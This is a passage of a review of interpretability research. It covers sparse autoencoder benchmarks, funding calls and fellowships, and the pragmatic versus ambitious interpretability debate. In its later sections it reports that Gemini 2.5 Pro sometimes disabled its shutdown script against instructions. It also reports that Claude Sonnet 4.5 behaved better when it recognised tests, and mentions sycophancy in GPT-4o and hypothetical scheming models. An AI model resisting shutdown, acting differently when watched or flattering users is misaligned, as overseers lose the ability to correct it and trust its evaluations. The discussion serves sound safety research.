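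The benchmark results don't favour top-down methods as a group. LAT, which Zou and colleagues introduced, and the linear probe both steered worse than the sparse autoencoder, even though the probe was among the best detectors. Evidently, a direction that separates two classes of text well can't always be used to make a model produce one of them.

The two rows for sparse autoencoders differ in how the feature was chosen. Using labelled examples instead of the published descriptions raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. A good detector therefore often existed, but the description had led to the wrong feature. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions partly explain the poor results, because they tend to be about single words and miss more abstract concepts.

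A classifier that only counted words reached a detection score of 0.914, so much of the task could be solved without looking inside the model. Small differences near the top of the table therefore mean little.

### Choosing features by their effect

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argued that researchers had been steering with the wrong features. It distinguished input features, which respond to something in the text, from output features, which make the model write something. One feature in an early layer of Gemma responded strongly to the word "primary". Strengthening it didn't make the model write about primary things, and at high strength the model wrote "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in a later layer raised the probability of "hair", and at the right strength it made the model write a coherent sentence about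 a girl with messy hair.

To find output features, Arad and colleagues gave the model a neutral opening ("In my experience,"), strengthened one feature and checked whether the words associated with its direction became more likely. This test takes a single run of the model and no labelled data. Few features scored highly as both input and output features, which explains why descriptions based on input had been a poor guide to steering.

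They then repeated the AxBench test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only the features with a high output score. Steering scores at the two layers rose to 0.546 and 0.470, from the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported. The claim of a two- to threefold improvement is based on this comparison.

The filter accounts for only part of that improvement. Arad and colleagues' own run without the filter already scored 0.293 and 0.387, perhaps because they drew different instructions or because the judge was unstable. The filter improved those scores by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2.

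The filtered average also covers only the concepts whose features passed, while the other methods were scored on every concept. Suppose four out of ten features pass and score 0.6 each, and the other six would have scored 0.1 each. The filtered average is 0.6, but the average over all ten concepts would be 0.3. The result supports the claim that some features steer well and can be found with little compute. It doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder is a good choice for steering towards a concept picked in advance.

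In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the feature descriptions instead. They matched features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the best matches. With these labels, steering scored close to LoRA on AxBench, though prompts still scored higher. Removing Arad and colleagues' output score from the selection made only a modest difference, so better labels seem to account for much of the improvement. Very sparse autoencoders steered no better than less sparse ones, which is another reason to doubt that sparsity measures usefulness.

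This selection, too, favours concepts that the autoencoder represents well. It also needs labelled posts, so the method is no longer unsupervised. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to a model. They think its value lies in research, for confirming that a feature's label is right.

More recent work focuses on predicting which features will steer well. In August 2026, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* reported that picking the features most correlated with a behaviour is not the best method. Features whose directions resemble that of a probe tend to work about equally well, so adding them could improve the selection. This approach uses a top-down method, the probe, to choose among features found by a bottom-up one, the sparse autoencoder.

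A month later, in *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) used the decoder's directions alone to predict how hard one would have to push each feature. The predictions were moderately good, with rank correlations of up to about 0.55 in absolute value. On Qwen3-8B, one of the models they tested, they could predict whether a feature would respond at all but not how hard one had to push it.

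### Whether the contests were fair

A common complaint is that probes get labelled examples while sparse autoencoders get none. This is true of the AxBench row in which the feature was chosen by its description, but Kantamneni and colleagues used the same labels to train probes on sparse autoencoder features and on raw activations. The probes trained on features usually did not perform better.

A better objection is that sparse autoencoders had little chance of winning, because the encoder computes its scores from the activations and the scores can't contain information that the activations lack. The only possible advantage is that a short list of meaningful features might make it harder to learn an accidental pattern. Smith and colleagues expected this advantage but later became unsure whether even an ideal sparse autoencoder would have it. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination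 of the concepts a model uses, and accidental patterns may also have their own features.

In a discussion of these results, Sam Marks, who had used sparse autoencoders to remove gender bias from a classifier, said he expected that probes on a few features might not generalise much better even if the autoencoder had decomposed the activations perfectly. He thought the experiments tested a claim about interpretability in general, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. He would have preferred a test in which people read descriptions of the features and removed the features that looked irrelevant.

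Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar on three tasks, using a language model to rank the features by relevance. Removing the less relevant features helped a little on two tasks, but the third seemed to need all eight. The gains were much smaller than the losses from changing the test texts, so accidental patterns were probably not the main problem.

Another mismatch arises when researchers use a sparse autoencoder to explain a steering vector. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* gives two reasons why the results are misleading. A steering vector is often the difference between two averages, so it doesn't look like the activations used to train the autoencoder. It may also point away from some features, but feature scores can't be negative. These problems may partly explain why Tripathy and Buckmann could not trace the difference between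 their mortgage applications to particular features.

### Concepts that nobody asked about

The comparisons on detection and steering all started with a concept chosen in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this is why sparse autoencoders did worse. Many methods are good at detecting a known concept or making a model mention it. But a probe can't answer a question such as "Which concepts predict whether people click on a headline?", because someone has to choose a concept before training the probe.

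A sparse autoencoder supplies a list of candidate concepts. One trained on speeches in the US Congress learned features for the national debt, price-gouging and criticism of Congress's inaction. Researchers can then check which features correlate with a speaker's party. "Unknown" here means only that nobody knew the concept was relevant; the concept itself may be familiar, as the national debt is.

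Smith and colleagues accidentally discovered a flaw in their dataset while using a sparse autoencoder. One of the features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks, and they found that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other differences in format before training any probes. The ordinary probe then outperformed the sparse autoencoder, but its excellent result depended partly on this cleanup. They doubted they would have noticed the problem with ordinary probes alone.

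But researchers also need baselines when they use sparse autoencoders for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues used one to find that the AI texts in a dataset for distinguishing AI from human writing were more likely to end in a full stop. They then ran an ordinary probe over millions of words of other text and found that it responded most to punctuation, which could have led them to the same conclusion. Marks mentions an exercise in which teams looked for a model's hidden objective, and searching the training data by meaning proved a good alternative to using sparse autoencoders. Another participant in the discussion thought it unclear whether sparse autoencoders suggest better hypotheses than methods that don't need access to a model's activations.

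Peng and colleagues' distinction explains which tasks sparse autoencoders did worse on than other methods, but it doesn't show that they do better on the rest. They may only seem better on those tasks because they have been compared with fewer strong methods.

### Claims that the results refute

The broadest claim that failed is that an autoencoder with lower reconstruction error at a given sparsity is more useful. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs and found no clear sign of this, and their best probes used autoencoders that were less sparse.

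The results also refute the specific expectation that features would make probes more reliable when data are scarce, noisy or different from the training set. Two teams tested it, and it failed on tasks ranging from grammar to harmful intent. AxBench and the study by Arad and colleagues show that choosing a feature for steering by the texts that activate it does not work as a general method.

There is also evidence, though less direct, against the hope that a sparse autoencoder would provide a complete list of a model's concepts. The "living room" feature that did not respond to French is hard to reconcile with a clean list of concepts, and so is the information lost in reconstruction. However, a failure to find "harmful intent" could mean either that the autoencoder missed the concept or that the model doesn't have it. Nobody has shown that sparse autoencoders are useless for steering or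 for suggesting hypotheses, and Smith and colleagues explicitly said they were not claiming that sparse autoencoders are useless.

### Comparing methods by their assumptions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, from December 2025, is named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It proposes treating any explanation as a simplified model for answering questions about the real one. Under this proposal, researchers should state which questions they want answered, how much each matters, what form an answer may take, and how they measure its errors. Stating these things for sparse autoencoders makes it easy to see how their contests with other methods differ.

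| | Kantamneni and colleagues | Wu and colleagues, steering | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this text have a given property? | What will the model write if we push it in this direction? | Which concepts predict an outcome? |
| Permitted answers | a classifier using activations, or one using a few features | a direction, a prompt or a finetuned model | any of the learned features |
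| Measure of error | AUC on unseen texts | a judge's rating | for example, predictions on unseen headlines |

A ranking in one column may not hold in another. Within a single benchmark, for example, the linear probe ranks near the top in detection but near the bottom in steering.

The paper also distinguishes two reasons why several explanations may fit equally well. With probes and sparse autoencoders, the data often don't determine a single answer, as with "house" and "mortgage", and the remedy is to restrict the permitted answers. With circuits, the network may really have several pathways that can each produce a behaviour on their own, so a more targeted intervention is needed.

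The paper recommends, as a minimum, also running every method on a network with random weights, as Adebayo and colleagues did with heat maps. On a randomised version of the language model BERT, a probe still picked up some information about whether film reviews were positive. Comparing two methods means little if both do nearly as well on a random network as on the trained one.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, from February 2026, sorts questions by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal claims. Refusal is its main example:

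- **Association:** do certain activations go together with refusals? A probe can answer this.
- **Intervention:** does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? This needs steering or a similar experiment.
- **Counterfactual:** for one prompt on which a jailbreak worked, which change would have led to a refusal?

Evidence for a claim at one level doesn't establish a claim at the next. A sparse autoencoder's low error is only evidence of an association, since it describes the activations the autoencoder has seen. Steering with a feature is an intervention, but even when it works, the direction may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use. Counterfactual questions are in principle easier to answer about networks than about patients, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, but it is hard to decide what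 else to hold fixed.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence supported. That figure depends on how readers interpret verbs such as "encodes", which many researchers may use loosely.

The paper argues that sparse autoencoder probes failed on new kinds of text because the training data left too many descriptions possible, not because of sparse autoencoders as such. This defence would be weak if it applied to every failure, but it comes with a testable remedy. A variant called the sparse shift autoencoder trains on pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. It provably recovers those concepts, apart from their order and scale, if they vary separately across the pairs, but it can't distinguish sentiment from topic, for example, if the two always change together.

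Both proposals are about stating the question properly, and neither prescribes a way to compare methods for discovering unknown concepts. Suppose a lender wants to audit its mortgage model. If its auditors already suspect that the model reacts to applicants' names, they have a known concept and should start with a probe and an intervention. To find out which method works best when they suspect nothing in particular, the lender could secretly train a copy of the model to penalise applicants who use a certain email provider. One team would get a sparse autoencoder, another a clustering program, and a third only the applications and a language model to read them. The lender could give each team the same time and budget, then record which teams name the email provider and how many false leads each reports first.

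## Grants, fellowships and investment

Experiments comparing interpretability methods cost money, and whoever pays can decide which methods to include. Since 2021, philanthropies concerned about risks from AI have funded a good deal of research on models' internals. Their calls for proposals are a good place to look for a classification's influence, because applicants have to fit the funder's categories to get a grant.

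### Open Philanthropy's call of 2021

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for research on aligning AI systems built with deep learning. Beckstead and Bergal, who ran the call, offered each project up to $1 million over a maximum of two years. Their four research directions were interpretability, measuring and forecasting risks, better techniques for human feedback, and truthful AI.

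Bergal and Beckstead (2021), in *Interpretability*, published the text for the first of these directions, which Chris Olah had written. The heading is general, but the conditions under it describe the research programme that Olah had named "mechanistic interpretability" a year earlier:

- Projects should map a network's parameters to algorithms that people can understand.
- Methods should be able to find algorithms nobody anticipated, without assuming in advance what the network computes.
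- Methods should work on standard, widely used networks.
- Methods should have a plausible path to a full mechanistic understanding, and the effort should not explode as models grow.

Olah also preferred a rigorous account of a small part of a model to a looser account of the whole.

Many established methods fail these conditions. Feature attribution can score the reasons for a loan refusal, but it does not turn any weights into an algorithm. A probe starts from a concept the researcher chose. Rule lists do not help with standard networks, although Olah would accept a network designed to be clear if it performed as well as others and was easy to train. He did not mention studies of whether people understand an explanation. Elsewhere, Open Philanthropy described interpretability more broadly, to include finding which input changes would change the output, so a letter telling a refused applicant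 what to change would have counted.

Olah was so strict because developers can test for safety problems they expect, but not for problems they haven't thought of. Programmers catch unexpected problems in ordinary software partly by reading the code, and he wanted auditors to be able to read networks in a similar way. His example was CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images with text. Researchers who looked inside it found units related to pregnancy, mental health and parental status, which a probe for race or gender would have missed. Most research on bias had ignored these characteristics.

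This is a good argument for methods that can reveal surprises, but a weaker one for requiring a path to full understanding. Smith and colleagues noticed the stray question marks in their dataset using a sparse autoencoder that was far from a complete account of the model. Full understanding was also a long way off. Olah estimated that researchers had reverse engineered about 30% of the units in InceptionV1, the best understood vision network. The largest circuit anyone had worked out contained about 50,000 parameters, while GPT-3, a leading language model of the time, had 175 billion.

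### The recipients of the 2021 call

The first published list of awards, Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, dates from April 2022. It gives a total of $14,459,002 and names 24 recipients, six of them for interpretability. Open Philanthropy later raised the total to $15,700,072 and named 23 recipients, five of them for interpretability. The newer list leaves out four people without an institution and adds three professors.

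Neither list divides the money by research direction. Five grants of average size would total about $3.4 million, and five at the $1 million maximum would total $5 million. Both totals are small compared with DARPA's programme, which probably cost tens of millions.

The recipients came from a wider range of research than the conditions suggest. David Bau of Northeastern University had just co-written the ROME paper on locating and editing facts. Ruth Fong of Princeton was known for heat maps that show which parts of an image matter to a classifier, and Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto worked on tracing a model's outputs to its training examples. The recipient lists don't include project descriptions, so these researchers may have proposed something new to suit the call, or the funder may have applied its conditions loosely.

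Bau's funding seems to have supported work he was already doing more than it changed his direction. ROME appeared in February 2022, two months before the awards. Open Philanthropy later gave Northeastern another $562,128 over two years for his research on interpreting large language models.

In the call, Olah asked whether researchers could "unfold" a network whose units respond to several unrelated things into a larger version in which each unit has one meaning. Sparse autoencoders became the most popular attempt to do this about two years later. The timing is consistent with the call having influenced this work, but much of the early research came from Anthropic, where Olah worked and which paid its own researchers. They would probably have pursued his question without the call.

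### The calls of 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, from early 2025, was larger and had far more categories. The funder expected to spend about $40 million in five months, in grants that would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. It listed 21 research areas, marked eight as favourites and warned applicants of a high bar for three others. Seven of the 21 areas came under "model transparency":

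- applications of white-box techniques, meaning those that use a model's internals (a favourite)
- monitoring activations with probes
- finding how models represent features
- small "toy" models for studying a puzzling phenomenon
- training models to put more of their reasoning into words
- benchmarks for interpretability
- more transparent architectures (high bar)

"Mechanistic interpretability" was not one of the headings. The detailed criteria, now on Coefficient Giving's website, also reversed some of the 2021 priorities. Probes had their own area. Anyone who proposed to steer a model through its activations had to compare the results with the best methods that ignore the model's internals, such as prompting and finetuning. Research on features had to address a specific weakness of sparse autoencoders and similar methods, because the funder wanted to avoid "an overfocus on a small fraction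 of the research landscape".

One of Open Philanthropy's favourite areas was estimating the probability of rare misbehaviour from the structure of a model's activations. Although this requires looking inside the model, Open Philanthropy put it under "trust from first principles", a group for research that could make models trustworthy without anyone understanding them in detail. A count of transparency grants would therefore leave it out.

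Work on clear models fared worst. Applicants proposing a new transparent architecture had to plan to build a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, which has only about 70 million parameters, and to show that it was easier to interpret than existing models. The performance requirement was lower than in 2021, when Olah wanted clear models to perform as well as ordinary ones. Still, the funder advised anyone with a choice of topics to avoid those with a high bar.

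Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropy, issued a call for interpretability research in 2026. It offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for one to three years, but only for research on deceptive behaviour in language models. Successful tools had to outperform methods that don't use a model's weights. The funder ruled out new training objectives for sparse autoencoders unless applicants also tested their effect on monitoring or steering. It also ruled out general-purpose auditing, forecasts of how models generalise and applications in science, unless the projects explicitly assessed an effect on deception. Applicants with other ideas could try its broader call, which offered up to $5 million for research on trustworthy AI.

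Because Schmidt Sciences restricted the call to deception, it had to define the term, which He and colleagues had complained that researchers seldom do. It counts a model's statement or action as deceptive if it contradicts what the model internally represents as true or best. Its examples include overconfidence, leaving out relevant facts and agreeing with users at the expense of truth. The definition depends on the model having an internal record of what is true, which it may not have for every question. Even so, applicants can see what a successful project would achieve much more clearly from this definition than from the word "interpretability".

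The table applies the three calls to some familiar kinds of research.

| Proposal | Open Philanthropy, 2021 | Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Schmidt Sciences, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for the reasons behind a loan refusal | no | no matching area | no |
| A probe for a chosen concept | no | yes, with strong baselines | yes, if it helps detect deception |
| The circuit behind a behaviour | yes | yes, especially in small networks | only with a test on deception |
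| A sparse autoencoder with lower error | yes, if it separates mixed features | unlikely | no |
| A new, more transparent language model | only if it performs as well | yes, with a high bar | only with a test on deception |
| A study of whether users understand explanations | no | no matching area | yes, if about deception |

The entries for probes changed the most. In 2021, a probe for a chosen concept did not meet the conditions. By 2026, Schmidt Sciences was calling supervised probing the best current method for detecting deceptive behaviour, which made it the method for new proposals to beat. Experimental results probably explain this change better than any classification does. The 2025 criteria cite a study in which steering with sparse autoencoder features did no better than prompting at reducing bias, and several other teams published similar comparisons around the same time.

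Open Philanthropy's 2025 call pointed applicants to three funding schemes run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The schemes cover systemic AI safety, new evaluations and agent software, and work with academics, and none has interpretability in its name. In July 2025 the Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million whose research areas include interpretability, game theory and cognitive science.

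These calls account for only part of the money. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving gave $400 million in 226 grants in 2025, about 70% of the listed funders' total, while Schmidt Sciences gave $10 million in 27 grants. Coefficient Giving's categories therefore matter more than any other funder's. But the *Bulletin* doesn't divide the totals by research area, and $40 million is only a tenth of what Coefficient Giving gave that year. Researchers can also get money from the same funder without applying through one of these calls.

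### Fellowships and staff

Fellowships pair newcomers with experienced mentors, often for a few months, and influence what the next researchers learn. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, published on 2 December 2026, Garg analysed the projects and mentors publicly listed by MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. He labelled each listing with research themes and treated it as a bet by senior researchers on what newcomers should learn.

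The approach is sensible, but the bets differ in size because one mentor may take a single fellow and another several. A public list also shows what mentors offer rather than which places they fill. The choice of fellowships favours research popular in the AI safety community. A doctoral student who studies explanations for loan applicants is also training in interpretability, but would never appear on these lists.

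Labels are another difficulty. SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026 and gave many several labels. One project, at the University of California, Berkeley, aims to detect harmful intentions in AI agents using representation engineering, Zou and colleagues' top-down alternative to the mechanistic approach. SPAR still labels it "mechanistic interpretability", along with "alignment" and "AI control".

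The method of counting then makes a big difference. Suppose that 40 of the 137 projects each had the mechanistic label and two others. Mechanistic interpretability would feature in 29% of projects, but its share would be only 10% if each project were divided equally among its labels. Either figure could correctly appear in a headline.

Sometimes the label is broader than the work. MATS's page for applicants is titled *AI Interpretability*, but one mentor there looks for "core skills in mech interp", such as running experiments on models and visualising the results. Olah's section of the 2021 call has the same mismatch. A newcomer could easily conclude that all interpretability research is mechanistic.

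Adding up fellows from different programmes also counts some people twice. *Where do AI safety fellows go* covers 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. About a fifth of the 647 had done more than one fellowship, and 13 had moved directly between MATS and SPAR.

Staff estimates are no more reliable. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worked on applying simple interpretability tools to concrete safety problems. But one of the papers it lists, on auditing a model for hidden objectives, has 35 authors, several of whom mostly work on other things. The people the review names include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Lee Sharkey, whose work on parameter decomposition aims at a much more complete account of a network. The range gives a rough size for a small field, but it is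 too imprecise to measure a change of ten or twenty people from one year to the next.

### Private investment

Companies can spend far more on interpretability than most philanthropies and don't have to publish research categories first. In April 2025 Goodfire, where Sharkey works, raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic. That was more than Open Philanthropy planned to spend on all 21 areas of its 2025 call for proposals.

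In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from the same month, Amodei confirmed that Anthropic was investing in interpretability startups. He wanted to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage in industries where customers need explanations, such as mortgage lending, where the law can rule out opaque models. So a company known for mechanistic research hoped to sell it for a purpose that people usually associate with explainable AI.

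In 2026 OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. Cammarata had argued in a blog post that neural networks may be easier to understand than people think, and the post drew both praise and scepticism. OpenAI seems to have been more interested in Cammarata and his results than in a category of research.

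### Citations and the use of findings

Money is only one sign of what a field values. In 2024, Marius Mosbach and colleagues tried to measure how much attention interpretability research gets from the rest of natural language processing. They built a citation graph of more than 185,000 papers, starting from the papers published at two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023, and surveyed 138 people in the field.

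Researchers working on other subjects often cited interpretability papers, and many of those surveyed considered the work important and used its findings or concepts. But Mosbach and colleagues read the most influential papers from outside interpretability and found that they tended to cite its findings without being driven by them. A citation may therefore mean only that the citing researchers knew about a result.

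The study treats interpretability and analysis as one subject, so it can't show whether mechanistic research got more attention than other kinds. Its graph, built from conference papers, also largely misses the newer mechanistic community's early blog and forum posts. A count of later papers would overstate growth after 2023, because some of the increase would come from people who had begun to submit to conferences the sort of work they used to post online.

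### Why mechanistic research grew

Concern about catastrophic risk attracted funding. In the 2021 call, Olah wrote about models that might behave well during training but pursue other goals afterwards, and Open Philanthropy gave similar reasons in 2025. But this concern can't explain which methods the funder favoured, because it stayed much the same while the funder's preferences moved from reverse engineering towards probes and practical tests.

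The prestige of a few people and laboratories explains more of that choice, at least at first. Open Philanthropy asked Olah to write the interpretability section of its call for proposals, and he recommended his own Circuits articles as a model. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, wrote in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* that he was much more optimistic about mechanistic interpretability than he had been four years earlier, and credited Olah with championing it. The funder probably chose Olah first and got his definition of "interpretability" with him, although the call's use of the word to mean his kind of work could also be called the influence of a classification. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that the label itself attracts funders, but this is harder to test because the label and the well-known laboratories nearly always appear together.

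Free tools must have helped too. The Circuits articles came with notebooks of code that anyone can run in a web browser, and Amodei notes that much interpretability research doesn't need huge computing resources, so a student with one graphics card could contribute. But Evan Murphy, a reader of the 2021 call, reported that finding the notebooks had taken him longer than expected, and he posted directions for others.

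The rise of language models is probably the largest cause of the growth in mechanistic research. Mechanistic research on vision grew more slowly than research on language, even though it had the same label, the same founders and the first tools, and in 2021 Olah still treated a vision network as the nearest thing to a fully understood model. This suggests that the label wasn't the main attraction. But language models can't be the whole explanation, because the older language processing community had studied them for years before the newer community's circuit research became popular.

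### New labels and new work

Part of the growth comes from relabelling. The Berkeley project on harmful intentions would involve the same experiments if SPAR had labelled it "representation engineering". Many language researchers who had long studied models' internals now call their work mechanistic.

The work has also changed greatly in ways that a count of labels would miss. In December 2025 Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving practical safety problems. A year later Lindsey (2026) described a similar move at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey's reasons include models that do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and recent incidents in which AI systems attacked real computers. Both teams still call their subject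 interpretability. They work for companies, so the wording of a grant call probably did not cause these moves.

Comparing the experiments that researchers ran before and after a grant would distinguish new work from new labels better than counting keywords. A researcher who trained probes before the grant and still trains them afterwards has changed only the label. For the 2021 call, the comparison is feasible because it would mean reading the papers of a few dozen recipients. Finding out what they would have done without the money would also require studying the unsuccessful applicants.

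Everyone who applied to the 2025 call had to send a 300-word expression of interest, so Coefficient Giving could publish how many it received in each of the 21 areas and how many it funded. These counts might show whether transparent architectures got little money because few people proposed them or because the funder turned them down. But applicants had read the warning about a high bar before applying, so the category itself could have reduced the number of proposals.

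## Full reverse engineering or measured usefulness

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic turned to practical safety problems and gave less priority to the older aim of working out everything a network computes. Researchers now call the older aim "ambitious" interpretability. Those who pursue it expect uses to follow from a complete and accurate account of the network. In the newer approach, called "pragmatic" interpretability, researchers start from a problem and study the model's internals only as far as that helps solve it.

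These labels classify research by its goal, but people on both sides want to make AI safe. They argue mostly about how to tell whether a project has made progress.

### Google DeepMind's argument for proxy tasks

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind think researchers can easily fool themselves into thinking they are making progress. As an example, they cite their own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of their 2024. New designs lowered the reconstruction error, but nobody knew how low it had to be or what a somewhat lower error would make possible. The team learned more by testing the autoencoders' features on tasks where other methods could do better.

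They now recommend working in this order:

1. Choose a safety goal, such as being able to test whether a future model is aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend.
2. Pick a narrower goal on the way there, which they call a North Star. Here it is to stop models from acting differently during tests.
3. Find a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for that goal. For instance, take a current model that behaves better when it recognises a test, and try to remove the difference.
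4. Try the simplest methods first, including prompts, probes, steering vectors and reading the model's written reasoning. Develop a new method only if these fail.

A proxy task is good enough if success at it would convince the researchers that they had made progress toward their North Star goal. Lower reconstruction error doesn't qualify because Nanda and colleagues can't see which goal it serves. A proxy task can still be about understanding. For example, teams in one exercise looked for a model's hidden objective, and researchers can also predict how a model will respond to a small change in the prompt and then check.

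Nanda and colleagues also allow open-ended exploration, but they set a time limit and aim to know within two weeks whether an idea is working. By the end of the exploration, they want a result they can state without interpretability terms, such as "adding this vector increases blackmail".

They illustrate the fourth step with a study of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was solving a series of maths problems in a computer terminal and learned that it would be shut down before it had finished them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The team read its written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added a sentence giving shutdown priority over the maths, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations. The result is convincing for this setting, but the team got the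 idea from reasoning that the model happened to write down.

Nanda and colleagues are willing for reverse engineering to continue, but they want to judge it by results on tasks, like everything else. They doubt anyone will come close to finishing it. The error of sparse autoencoders shows no sign of going away. Self-repair, in which a network partly compensates for a disabled component, makes causal interventions hard to interpret. A model that reasons at length and uses tools runs its network thousands of times for one task, with some randomness each time, which makes the computation much harder to describe than a single prediction.

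Nanda and colleagues say that their approach isn't mechanistic interpretability and that the name doesn't matter. They want to keep the community's skills, such as working with activations and testing hypotheses about strange behaviour. Their advice depends on wanting results within about ten years. Someone who expects very capable AI to take much longer has less reason to hurry, although Nanda and colleagues think frequent feedback would speed up long projects too.

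### Making Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware of tests

Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with a steering vector, which they derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The usual way to do this is to subtract one set of activations from the other,

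v = h(prompt that suggests a test) − h(prompt that suggests real use),

and then to steer the model in the opposite direction while it takes the alignment tests. With its awareness of tests weakened, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this vector, even though researchers had spent years developing them, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions.

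The experiment gave Anthropic good reason to doubt the 0%, but it doesn't show that the true rate is 8%. Suppose the steered model misbehaved in 8 of 100 test scenarios. The steering only partly removed the awareness. If it worked in half of the scenarios and all 8 cases came from that half, removing the awareness everywhere might have produced 16 cases. But steering also disturbs a model in other ways. If equally strong steering in an unrelated direction had produced 5 cases, only about 3 of the 8 would be due to the loss of awareness. Nanda and colleagues call this a core difficulty of such work. Even an accurate figure would apply only to the test scenarios, which may be unlike ordinary use.

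The choice of vector also matters. Several vectors completely stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning that it might be in a test, but didn't lead it to blackmail anyone. A team that kept trying vectors until misbehaviour increased would be selecting vectors that cause misbehaviour, whether or not they do so by suppressing awareness. Nanda and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the vector by how well it suppresses awareness and checking the misalignment rate only at the end. This is sound advice, but it doesn't settle which result to trust when several vectors suppress all mention of tests and give different misalignment rates.

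Nanda and colleagues' best example in support of proxy tasks also fits the recommended method less well than one might expect, because it came from a team that mostly works without such tasks. By their account, the work began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey considers objective tasks useful for checking a finding at the end, but not much help during the research. Nanda and colleagues reply, perhaps rightly, that his team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is a lot left to discover, so other researchers shouldn't expect the same luck.

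A few months earlier, Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that he still had no success story to point to in AI safety. He considered the case of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had become extremely flattering. People noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it through training and a new system prompt, apparently without analysing circuits or activations. The work on Sonnet 4.5 comes closer to what Potts wanted, since looking inside the model changed what its developers believed about it, although the work repaired the test rather than the model.

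### Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied to the DeepMind post within days, giving his personal opinion. His *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) offers two reasons for wanting to understand networks fully.

The first is that behaviour often can't show which of two hypotheses is true. A scheming model and an honest one may give the same answers in every test. Gao compares this to finding a bug in a program. A programmer can insert lines that print a few values, run the program, guess and try again, learning only a little each time. A debugger shows the whole state of the program, so the same programmer may see at once that several assumptions were wrong.

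His second reason is that future AI systems will probably be very different from today's. If nobody knows why a method works, nobody can tell when it will stop working. For instance, it would help to know how Sonnet 4.5 recognises a test and how this affects its behaviour. Developers could then check whether the next model works the same way before relying on the same kind of vector again.

Gao accepts that a field needs feedback, but thinks ambitious research already has it. He describes two sorts of measure. One tests descriptions of features. Researchers predict a feature's activity from its description alone, replace the real values in the model with the predicted ones, and check whether the model still performs as well. The other tests circuits by disabling everything outside the circuit and checking whether the behaviour survives. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions.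 Gao sees this as a reason to keep going, because a measure that nobody has come near to maximising can still guide research for years.

His evidence of progress comes from OpenAI's weight-sparse models. Most of their weights are zero, so each unit has few connections and a circuit can spread to fewer parts of the model.

A well-known study from 2022 examined how a small language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The circuit that picks "Mary" contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, more than 1,500 channels in total, and the study didn't try to explain the model's other layers. By comparison, Gao and his colleagues can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity in the weight-sparse models with about half a dozen channels and units, and a person can often understand the resulting circuit in a day.

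Gao's team also used a somewhat harder test. Researchers commonly disable a component by replacing its activation with an average. If they average over sentences like those in the task, the result still carries whatever those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, so the circuit doesn't have to compute it. Gao's team instead averaged over the model's entire training text, which removes this information.

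This is progress on explaining small behaviours, but some of the simplicity comes from how the models were trained. OpenAI trained new networks to be easy to explain, whereas the 2022 study had to work with an existing one. Gao acknowledges this and guesses that researchers could extend the technique to existing models, perhaps by tying a sparse model to a small part of an ordinary one. He also reports that units picked at random from a weight-sparse model are much less clear than those in the circuits his team isolated. His next target is an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

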